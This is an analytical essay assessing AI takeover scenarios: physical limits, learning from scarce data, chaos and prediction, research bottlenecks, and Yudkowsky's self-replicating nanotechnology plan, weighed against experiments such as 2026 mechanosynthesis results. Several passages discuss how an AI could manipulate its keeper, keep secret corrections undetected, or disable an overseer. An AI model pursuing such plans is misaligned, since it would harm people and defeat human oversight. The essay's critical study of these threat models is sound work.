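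Carroll starts from the Core Theory, which combines the known particles and forces with Einstein's account of gravity. It does not cover places where gravity is extremely strong. It is an effective theory, so its predictions should hold for particles colliding below a certain energy, whatever happens above it. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10^11 electronvolts per particle. Chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts, and Carroll's definition of everyday life, which is generous enough to include nuclear reactions in the Sun, stops at 10^9 electronvolts.

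Undiscovered particles could still be all around us, but Carroll concludes that the particles and forces still to be found are too weak, too rare or too short-lived to matter in everyday life. If a particle affects electrons, smashing electrons into their antiparticles should sometimes create it. Measurements at CERN rule out any unknown light particle that interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the 10^21 or so that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits an atom. Experiments have also ruled out any new force that reaches a millimetre or more and has at least a thousandth of the strength of gravity. Carroll thinks the last discovery of a particle or force that anyone put to technological use was arguably the pion, in 1947.

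The obvious objection is that people have felt this confident before. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a blog about computational complexity, suggests that the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton would have said the same, and remarks that everyday life now includes satellite navigation, which depends on relativity. Rabinowitz, in *Do the Laws of Nature and Physics Agree About What is Allowed*, says many scientific laws have turned out to be more limited than physicists had thought. Carroll's answer is that the Core Theory, unlike earlier theories, specifies where it should work. This is a good answer if the principles behind it are right, and he admits that they may not be. For example, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, and act inside a brain but not inside a melon.

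Other critics question particular assumptions. Adlam argues in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) that physicists should not assume that large-scale events depend entirely on smaller-scale ones. The physicist Don Page points out in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. These are reasons to leave some probability for surprises, but they are not evidence for any particular surprise, such as a faster-than-light signal or a battery that never runs down.

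New physics can also rule out things that once seemed possible. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, but Einstein's theory of relativity did. An inventor in the early nineteenth century could still hope to build a machine that turned all the heat it drew from the sea into work, but the second law of thermodynamics later ruled it out. Anyone who counts on undiscovered laws to remove an obstacle has to explain why those laws wouldn't add another one instead.

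Carroll's argument leaves plenty of room for undiscovered inventions, because he says only that we know the basic rules, not everything we can build with them. A superintelligence might also study physics outside the everyday conditions he describes, by building a particle accelerator far more powerful than any of ours. But it would need land, magnets, electricity and many years of construction before it could make the discovery that was supposed to remove such needs.

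## How far can thinking replace observation and experiment?

A system that had to build a particle accelerator before it could discover new physics would be short of data, however intelligent it was. Some defenders of the takeover argument expect a superintelligence to need much less data than we do. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

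### Three frames of a falling apple

In Yudkowsky's story, a human race with an average IQ of 140 sees the stars flicker, one bit a second, and realises that the bits form a picture of objects in another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth, people have worked out enough of that universe's physics to predict almost exactly what the picture will show. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw.

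Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so on average it can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits can single out one possibility from about a million. A small webcam picture contains some seven million bits before compression, and a few thousand would probably be enough to write down the equations of general relativity, so the number of bits is not the obstacle. He compares this limit on learning to the power of a supernova, which is also finite. He would like to say that not even a superintelligence will come close to the limit, but adds, "I don't trust my ability to set limits".

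A bit is useful only if it depends on the thing you want to know about. Yudkowsky mentions this condition, and the computational physicist who writes as titotal centred a long 2023 analysis of the apple on it. A 400-megapixel picture taken in a dark room with the lens cap on reveals hardly anything about the room.

According to titotal, a superintelligence could learn a good deal from the first few frames of a video of a falling apple. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. From the apple's positions in three frames, the system can calculate two speeds and see that the apple is accelerating. After that, each frame adds less, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing new.

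None of these frames shows that masses attract each other, which is the main idea of Newton's theory. If two apples fall side by side, they speed up equally and do not visibly approach each other. To a mind that has never heard of the earth, this looks like evidence against attraction. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

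Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it with centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts, and with photographs of starlight passing the sun during an eclipse. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's analysis came from computer animations, as titotal reveals at the end. The two programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced from the pictures that either theory was true.

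Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was talking about forming a hypothesis, not confirming it. His wording supports them, since he adds that general relativity would perhaps not be the system's leading hypothesis. One reader of titotal's analysis also argues that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with the geometry of curved spaces. titotal doubts this because Einstein already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, neither of which can be learned from three frames of an apple.

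One of titotal's own examples gives the modest claim some support. He suggests that the apple might be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started towards general relativity in 1907 by noticing that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from steady acceleration. A mind that already had the mathematics might well start towards the theory in the same way.

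Three video frames of a falling apple cannot favour Einstein's theory over Newton's, because both predict the same pictures. If a system thought Newton's theory a hundred times as likely as Einstein's before it saw the apple, it should still think so afterwards. It could list general relativity among a thousand candidate theories and still not know which to use in designing a machine. The claim that the system would think of the right theory is therefore weaker than it sounds, because thinking of a theory is only part of discovering that it is true.

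In practice, a system that could read the internet would not need the apple, because it could look up general relativity and the experiments that support it. It would lack data that nobody has recorded, such as how worn the bearings are in a particular turbine in a Chilean power station, and it could not work that out from the laws of physics.

### Why small errors grow

Even with exact knowledge of the laws of nature, an AI could not predict everything. One reason, which Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson investigated for AI Impacts in 2023, is that many systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so two nearly identical beginnings soon lead to quite different results. This can happen even if nothing about the system is random.

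How far ahead anyone can predict such a system is roughly

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If δ is the error in measuring how the system starts, the error after a time t is δ × e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. The prediction is no longer good enough once this error exceeds Δ, the largest error we are willing to accept. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon, T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ, where ln is the natural logarithm.

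Large improvements in measurement extend the forecast horizon only modestly, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. An error doubles in a time of ln 2/λ, and measuring ten times as accurately adds ln 10/λ to the horizon, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every day, a tenfold improvement adds a little over three days of useful forecasts, and a millionfold improvement adds about twenty.

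*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example with three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps of 5 centimetres. If the ball arrives very slightly to one side of where you expected, it hits a different part of the curved surface and bounces off at a different angle, so its path moves further from the predicted one on the way to the next bumper. With these measurements, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

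An error of a tenth of a millimetre in the ball's starting position, about the width of a hair, grows to 2 centimetres in a little over three bounces, and by then you cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Reducing the initial error to the size of an atom, a millionfold improvement, extends the prediction to about twelve bounces. Heninger says nobody could do better, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely. That limit is too strict for a steel ball, since quantum uncertainty affects heavy objects much less than light ones. For a ball of 80 grams, it would allow roughly twenty bounces. But every ten extra bounces require about ten million times the precision, so even a much better engineer would soon reach the limit of what she could predict.

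The weather may be harder to predict than pinball. The formula allows a prediction horizon of any length if you measure accurately enough. But Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that the equations of fluid motion seem to have a fixed horizon that no accuracy can extend, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. For example, if the first improvement in accuracy adds four days and each later one adds half as many as the one before, the total gain will never exceed eight days.

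*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) adds that a computing agent has no general method for calculating how far ahead it can predict. As with the halting problem, methods can still work in particular cases, such as the pinball table.

### People as chaotic systems

Chaos rules out some AI takeover stories. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI system in a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because chaos would make some step unpredictable. AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

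A more serious worry is that a system could simulate a person's brain, test thousands of arguments on the simulation and use the one that worked. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and where they do, small errors typically grow large in less than a second. Even a simulation as accurate as physics permits would then stop matching the real brain almost at once. AI Impacts takes this as a reason to think that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers suppose.

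That seems right about perfect simulation, but Jim Rutt, the former telephone hacker, talked people into things without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may be possible to predict the statistics of human behaviour without predicting what a particular person will do next. It also suggests checking how much the most skilled human manipulators have achieved, which would be a better guide to persuasion than the behaviour of single neurons.

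Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman conclude more broadly that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers have higher cognitive abilities than mayors and chief executives. If they are right, a human chief executive with AI advisers might be able to compete with an AI one. AI Impacts doubts this, because a mayor may need charm as well as intelligence, and many of the things people do badly are not chaotic.

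### Steering without predicting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent doesn't need to predict a system it can steer. If you stand a metre-long broom on your palm a tenth of a degree off vertical, then shut your eyes and keep your hand still, it will lean by twenty degrees after about a second and a half. With your eyes open, you can keep it up for minutes, because you see it start to fall and move your hand. You know it will still be upright a minute from now, even though you never predict where it will be.

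A system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes, so an agent that understands it well can move it a long way with little effort. Between 1982 and 1985, NASA engineers used small amounts of leftover fuel and repeated passes of the moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet. They measured where the spacecraft was and corrected its path along the way, because they could not have set the whole course in advance with one push.

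This reply is good, and it changes what the horizon formula means for a takeover. If Δ is the largest error the agent can still correct, T is the longest it can go without observing again. AI Impacts says, for instance, that someone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust her actions every day. In a separate discussion of chaos in people, it says that humans might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but the controller would need to be able to influence them faster than the chaos grows.

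Steering therefore needs continued access. An AI system that can say only one sentence to its keeper before he switches it off has no chance to correct its course, while one with bank accounts, telephone lines and thousands of copies of itself has many. But people might notice any of these corrections. If a secret plan needs one correction a day, and each has a 1% chance of giving the plan away, the chance of getting through a year unnoticed is under 3%. If it needs only one a week, the chance is about 59%.

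One commenter on the AI Impacts investigation points out that someone closely watching a system can undo an intruder's small pushes to it, even if she is much less intelligent than the intruder, because she sees each change soon after it happens. For example, a bank clerk can freeze a suspicious account without knowing what the money was for. The intruder's best response is to disable her or cut off her information first, which is a larger and more visible action than a small push.

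Chaos is therefore a strong objection to any plan that relies on one clever act and a long chain of consequences, but a weak one if the system stays involved and keeps adjusting. Someone defending the claim that a smarter system would find a way can answer the objection by switching to the second kind of plan, but the system then needs access and secrecy for longer.

### A month of weather, with hindsight

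For decades most meteorologists have put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) gives a reason for caution about citing this as a limit that no machine could pass. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that learned from past weather instead of calculating with physics equations, and obtained forecasts that stayed useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33.

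The researchers started with the best available record of the atmosphere on a given day in 2020 and had GraphCast forecast from it. They compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated what change to the starting conditions would have made the forecast more accurate, and repeated this many times. They fitted the first two days, then extended the period three days at a time. In 732 trials fitted over two weeks of weather, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the smallest reduction was 77%. They produced the month-long forecasts by fitting up to 32 days in a smaller set of 61 cases.

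Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because making them required knowing the weather they were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. They say they have no method of finding such conditions in real time, so their claim, even if accepted, would not improve a forecast for next month.

It is also unclear whether the new starting conditions were better or merely hid GraphCast's faults. In a different model, Pangu-Weather, they reduced the error at four days by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. On the other hand, the changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, and on average they strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests the record understates.

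Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this doubt on 36 dates in 2017. Adjusting only the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79%, and adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%. So a forecast that closely fits the real weather does not show that the starting conditions were right. They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model. Under this rule, the new starting conditions improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, compared with 79% without it. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit on the predictability of the atmosphere itself.

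Another reason for doubt is that AI weather models may not be chaotic in the right way. Selz and Craig explain in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in conventional simulations, tiny disturbances grow quickly in storm clouds and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. According to the magazine Eos, an earlier study by the two researchers found that AI models failed to reproduce this growth. Vonich and Hakim answer that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another run of the model, so perhaps small disturbances matter less than people thought.

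Nobody has settled this. The two-week figure comes partly from extrapolating the behaviour of early computer models, and it was never as well established as the speed of light. Critics should therefore not treat it as a hard limit, but these results are not evidence that a superintelligence would forecast a month ahead.

### What slows research down

Most plans for an AI takeover depend on inventing things. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what would limit a very intelligent system's progress in science. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Likewise, more intelligence may help little when something else is scarce.

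His list has five items. The outside world has its own speed, and thinking about cells and animals doesn't make them grow faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas and few new measurements. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than we do. People impose constraints through laws, habits and refusal to cooperate. Finally, the laws of physics rule some things out.

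Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of these limits in time, except the laws of physics. For example, a clever biologist can design a quicker experiment, or test on cells instead of animals. He predicts that AI could achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years. Amodei sells AI and his forecast is bold, but even he expects the work to take years.

How much a superintelligence could speed up research depends on how much of the research is thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, four thinking and six waiting for experiments. A system that thought instantly would finish in six years. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only half of them, it would finish in three. Better judgement about experiments therefore matters more here than speed of thought, and nobody knows how many experiments a superintelligence could skip.

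Sometimes the observations needed to answer a question have already been published. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and others described similar features of the blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone had connected the two. He suggested from reading alone that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial supported him three years later. A system that had read everything would probably find many such connections. But Swanson's suggestion still needed the trial, because plausible treatments often fail.

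### Mathematics, an enzyme and a laboratory

Results published in 2026 suggest that AI has advanced fastest where it needs no new observations. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

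The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the collection in between and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the early failures may have been due to faults in the problems. Even so, the rise is very large, and anyone who took the 5% as a sign of a lasting limit would have been wrong within about a year. Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject, though, because all the information needed to solve a problem follows from its statement and from known mathematics, and a computer can often check an answer at once.

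Biology is different, as a dispute about an enzyme system illustrates. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI system Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed something valuable, but it did not replace the laboratory work. We would need to know what Claude suggested before and after it saw the group's findings to judge how much its thinking achieved.

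Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps people do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use mid-2025 AI systems or a group that had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main series of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

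This does not show that the advice was useless, because a trial with so few successes, four in one group and five in the other, could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. On individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. The AI systems in the trial were also more than a year older than the one that nearly completed FrontierMath, so some of the contrast with mathematics may be due to better models rather than to the difference between proofs and laboratory work.

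The trial does show that a beginner with good advice still has much to learn by hand. A superintelligence might avoid this problem by hiring experienced technicians or running automated equipment, but it would then depend on the technicians' cooperation or on equipment that somebody had built and kept supplied. Anyone who expects it to invent something in secret, such as molecular machines, therefore has to explain which experiments it could skip and where it would do the rest.

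## Does the nanotechnology scenario survive inspection?

The best-known story about secretly invented molecular machines comes from Yudkowsky. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, claims that a sufficiently capable system could easily overpower us and do without our infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology. The system designs microscopic machines, gets people to make a crude first version without knowing what they are helping with, and uses that to make better ones. The final machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread round the world and kill everyone at once. If this worked, it would also answer the objection about the power stations, since the system could use the machines to build its own.

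Yudkowsky calls the story a lower bound on what such a system could do, since a mind better than his would think of a better plan. As with Bostrom's nerve gas example, the story sets that bound only if the plan in it would work.

### Drexler's factories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that build things molecule by molecule. He published detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces letters in which he summarises the idea to the chemist Richard Smalley. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. In Drexler's factory, a tiny arm would press a reactive molecule against the exact spot where it should bond. Conveyors would bring the parts, computers would direct the arms, and larger arms would join small pieces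 into bigger ones. A desktop-sized factory could make many products, including another factory.

The arm has to hold its position although heat makes everything at this scale shake. If the arm behaves like a spring, its typical error is

σ = √(k × T / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature in kelvins and s the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. This is accurate enough to choose one atom and not the next, and it explains why Drexler wanted very stiff materials. He also calculated that an arm could carry out about a million steps a second, with suitably chosen molecules, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

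A machine made of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second could copy itself in about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same and nothing ran short, the copies would together weigh a tonne within a day.

Drexler's calculations do not cover everything the takeover story needs. His factories would be fixed machines with a clean interior and a supply of prepared ingredients, and he told Smalley that they would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Yudkowsky's machines would have to survive outdoors and find their own ingredients there. Drexler also had no finished plan for building the first factory, which he said would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages. *Nanofactory*, a page by supporters of the idea, calls *Nanosystems* a "preliminary case" and lists four abilities that engineers would still have to develop.

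### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine could control a reaction only by controlling every atom around the reaction site. It would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they are themselves made of atoms, and too sticky to release the atoms they held. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

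Drexler answered in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are bonded together, so the arm only has to hold the molecule. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, also work without fingers. Smalley replied that the machine would then need something like enzymes, which work only in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, because an arm that brings two molecules together only at the right place and angle prevents most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote in his last letter that pushing molecules together causes a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

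Drexler was right about the fingers, and Smalley's argument about water was weak. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents with almost no water, and factories make silicon crystals without any enzymes. In a 2004 letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler says he has heard of scientists who share Smalley's conclusions, but of none who will defend the claim about water. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and said nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

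But a proposal that survives criticism may still not work. The letters did not settle Smalley's good question about the list of reliable reactions. Reliability matters because errors accumulate. A machine that could not repair its errors would have to fail less than once in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. Only experiments could show whether any real reaction came close to that rate.

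### Ten months on diamond

The physicist titotal, who analysed the video of the falling apple, looked for those experiments. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal traces Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a 2021 tweet and finds no scientific work that uses it. Scientists had, however, researched building with diamond and similar materials. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a group that hoped to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and sell working nanofactories by 2030.

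Nearly all of the group's work was theoretical. In one paper, the group simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Letting go is the hard part, because the tool can hold the pair only by bonding with it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the version with germanium atoms at the joint failed four times out of five, and the version with silicon failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two tools that touched could also stick together and ruin each other.

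Only one team, led by the University of Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, tried experiments. Moriarty, who had begun as a critic of Drexler's ideas, told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. A misshapen microscope tip is fairly easy to repair in place on silicon, but on diamond the researchers had to move it to a metal sample for repair and then back. The team turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but never placed carbon on diamond.

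Moriarty said that we are a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had used a microscope tip to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least sixty years at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. He also quoted Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that the technology would arrive by 2010.

### Carbon on silicon

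titotal described this line of research as fairly dead, and that is no longer true. In May 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that it could place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. Freitas and Merkle helped write the paper. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe a microscope that works upside down. Normally a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. Here tall molecules stand on the surface and act as the tips, and the flat end of a silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms, attached by a germanium atom to a cage of carbon.

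The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot. They take a protective iodine atom off one of the molecules and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When the carbon bonds with the silicon, they pull the chip away. The bond to the germanium breaks and the pair stays on the chip. They then move to a fresh molecule for the next pair.

The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X. They also added new pairs to existing ones, forming chains of four carbon atoms that rise from the surface. These chains are a first step towards the kind of structure that Moriarty said nobody had built.

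| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps succeed in a row about 70% of the time. If each placement had a 93% chance of success, a hundred in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

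A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the choice of tool and surface. The team used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, without preparing a reactive spot, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. This limited them to about five targeted steps in a row. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin instead of 4. That is impressive, but a tool that failed once in 200 attempts would still have about a 44% chance of succeeding 163 times in a row.

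These results are good evidence against Smalley's suggestion that mechanical positioning would hardly ever give the desired reaction. They also suggest that titotal was too harsh in calling the old tool calculations useless for building a nanofactory, since the new tool also combines a carbon cage with germanium. But the chip is silicon, not diamond, and the work takes place in a vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero. Chemists make the tools in advance by ordinary methods, and a microscope enormously larger than the product does the positioning. Nothing in these experiments copies itself. It took people more than twenty years to get from the first simulations to an X of eighteen atoms, though few worked on it and they had little money.

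### Could it work the first time?

A superintelligence would not have to work at that speed. The fastest versions of the scenario assume that it can design the machines by calculation and that they will work almost at once. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply written a week after Yudkowsky's essay, asked whether a system could destroy us without trial and error.

In an earlier essay, titotal explained why calculation is so difficult here. Physicists know the equation that governs electrons in a material, but every electron affects every other one. A computer would have to store 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to describe the 28 electrons in a small piece of salt crystal using only ten points in each direction. Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compared two of them, assuming the faster one takes a minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer.

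| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the more accurate method is off by 8% on a basic electrical property of diamond. titotal estimates a more than 99% chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan cannot practically be calculated.

That figure seems too high. titotal asks whether a computer can predict the behaviour of any material to within 1%, but a designer can choose a material that is easy to predict and allow for errors. Engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, by making them sturdier than necessary. titotal's argument is much stronger against a plan that needs several new kinds of machine, each of which has to build the next, because a small error in the first may stop the second from working.

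*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, argues that no amount of intelligence could remove the need for experiments. A designer must learn, among other things, how the new parts behave when they touch each other, which nobody has measured. The post considers four objections.

A new circuit board sometimes works the first time it is built from a drawing, because engineers have already tested every chip on it thousands of times. No such catalogue of tested parts exists for nanomachines. The system might instead simulate everything, but the post rejects this for much the same reasons as titotal does. It might start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would still need a great deal of research to make them carry out its instructions. Or it might disguise its experiments as something harmless. The post answers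 that the system needs facts about nanomachines in particular, which unrelated experiments would not supply.

One reader replied that the system could have its first machines run the experiments, trying several designs and keeping whichever worked, without sending results back to anyone. This is a clever way to avoid a laboratory, but a machine that tests designs, measures the results and chooses between them is more complicated than one that doesn't, and it too would have to work the first time.

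The post therefore makes a good case against a plan with no experiments. It leaves open how many experiments a superintelligence would need, which matters more than whether the first attempt works. In a comment on titotal's investigation, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether a million superintelligences could invent nanofactories within a few years. He thinks it 95% likely that some material would allow a nanofactory far more impressive than living things. titotal is equally confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, although he doesn't know how much more impressive. They disagree more about diamond, to which Kokotajlo gives an 80% chance and titotal at most 10%.

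Kokotajlo and titotal largely agree that a way exists, and disagree mainly about carrying it out. Kokotajlo puts the chance of success in a few years at about 50%, but admits this is a guess. titotal thinks experiments would hold the system back, because it would have to either hire people, who work at human speed, or wait for people to build an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo answers that the laboratory might take a year or two with an obedient nation's help. titotal asks how a whole nation would keep the secret, and why a system with that much control over people would still need nanotechnology. The second question is a serious problem for the scenario, because nanotechnology was supposed to explain how the system gets power. The system might still want nanotechnology so that it could later do without people, but it would already have gained much of that power by other means.

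### Protein structures as a precedent

Yudkowsky replied to the LessWrong post with the best precedent for his side, the prediction of protein shapes. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and for decades scientists could not reliably predict that shape from the chain's sequence. Yudkowsky says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't do it. He considered it the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen because they were easy to predict. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments do. Yudkowsky says the argument against one-shot nanobots would also have ruled this out.

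This is good evidence for the weak form of the reply. A method existed even though experts had failed to find one and the calculation looked hopeless from first principles. AlphaFold 2 learned patterns that made it unnecessary to simulate the forces on every atom as the chain folded. Titotal's figures cannot exclude this sort of shortcut.

But AlphaFold learned those patterns from the sequences of many millions of proteins and from about 170,000 protein structures, which scientists had determined by experiment and collected in a public database since 1971. Evolution produced those proteins, and related proteins in different species keep nearly the same shape while their sequences change. The pattern of changes gives clues to which parts touch. Nanomachines have no evolved relatives to compare and no similar database. AlphaFold therefore shows that a machine can get much more out of existing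 data than experts expected, but not that it can succeed without data.

AlphaFold 2 also left a good deal unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it. It is less reliable for flexible parts, and knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know what it does. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that predicting how proteins fit together was still far off, but AlphaFold 3 made considerable progress on this in 2024. Biologists can also design proteins that do not occur in nature, as they had begun to do before 2008, but they usually make and test many candidates to find a few that work.

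Yudkowsky was more cautious than he needed to be about protein structures, but far too optimistic that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Citing only the protein prediction makes pessimism about technology look less accurate than it has been.

### If the example fails

Suppose further research showed that the nanotechnology story could not work. The remaining support for Yudkowsky's general claim would depend on what the story had been doing in the argument. Write N for "the nanotechnology route would work" and G for "the system could overpower us and do without us by some route". Then

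P(G) = P(N) + P(not N) × P(G, if not N)

Anna and Ben might each give the nanotechnology a 60% chance of working. Anna can think of few other routes, so she gives G only a 20% chance if the nanotechnology fails. Her overall probability of G is 68%, and it drops to 20% when she learns of the failure. Ben thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly find another route, so he gives G a 90% chance without nanotechnology. His overall probability drops only from 96% to 90%. The nanotechnology was most of Anna's evidence for G, but for Ben it only illustrated something he believed for other reasons.

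Ben's position is consistent, but he has to say what those reasons are. If his only reason is that the system would be smarter, he is using the strong form of the reply. He also can't count the 2026 experiments as support for the general claim unless he would have counted their failure against it.

Yudkowsky uses the nanotechnology example at least partly as evidence. In *AGI Ruin* he says he chose it because people have analysed in detail what looks physically attainable, and that this is enough to make his point. He should therefore lose some confidence if the analysis turns out not to cover the machines he describes. Losing the example should also make other routes a superintelligence might take look less promising if he chose nanotechnology as the most likely to work, but it would matter little if he picked it at random from many.

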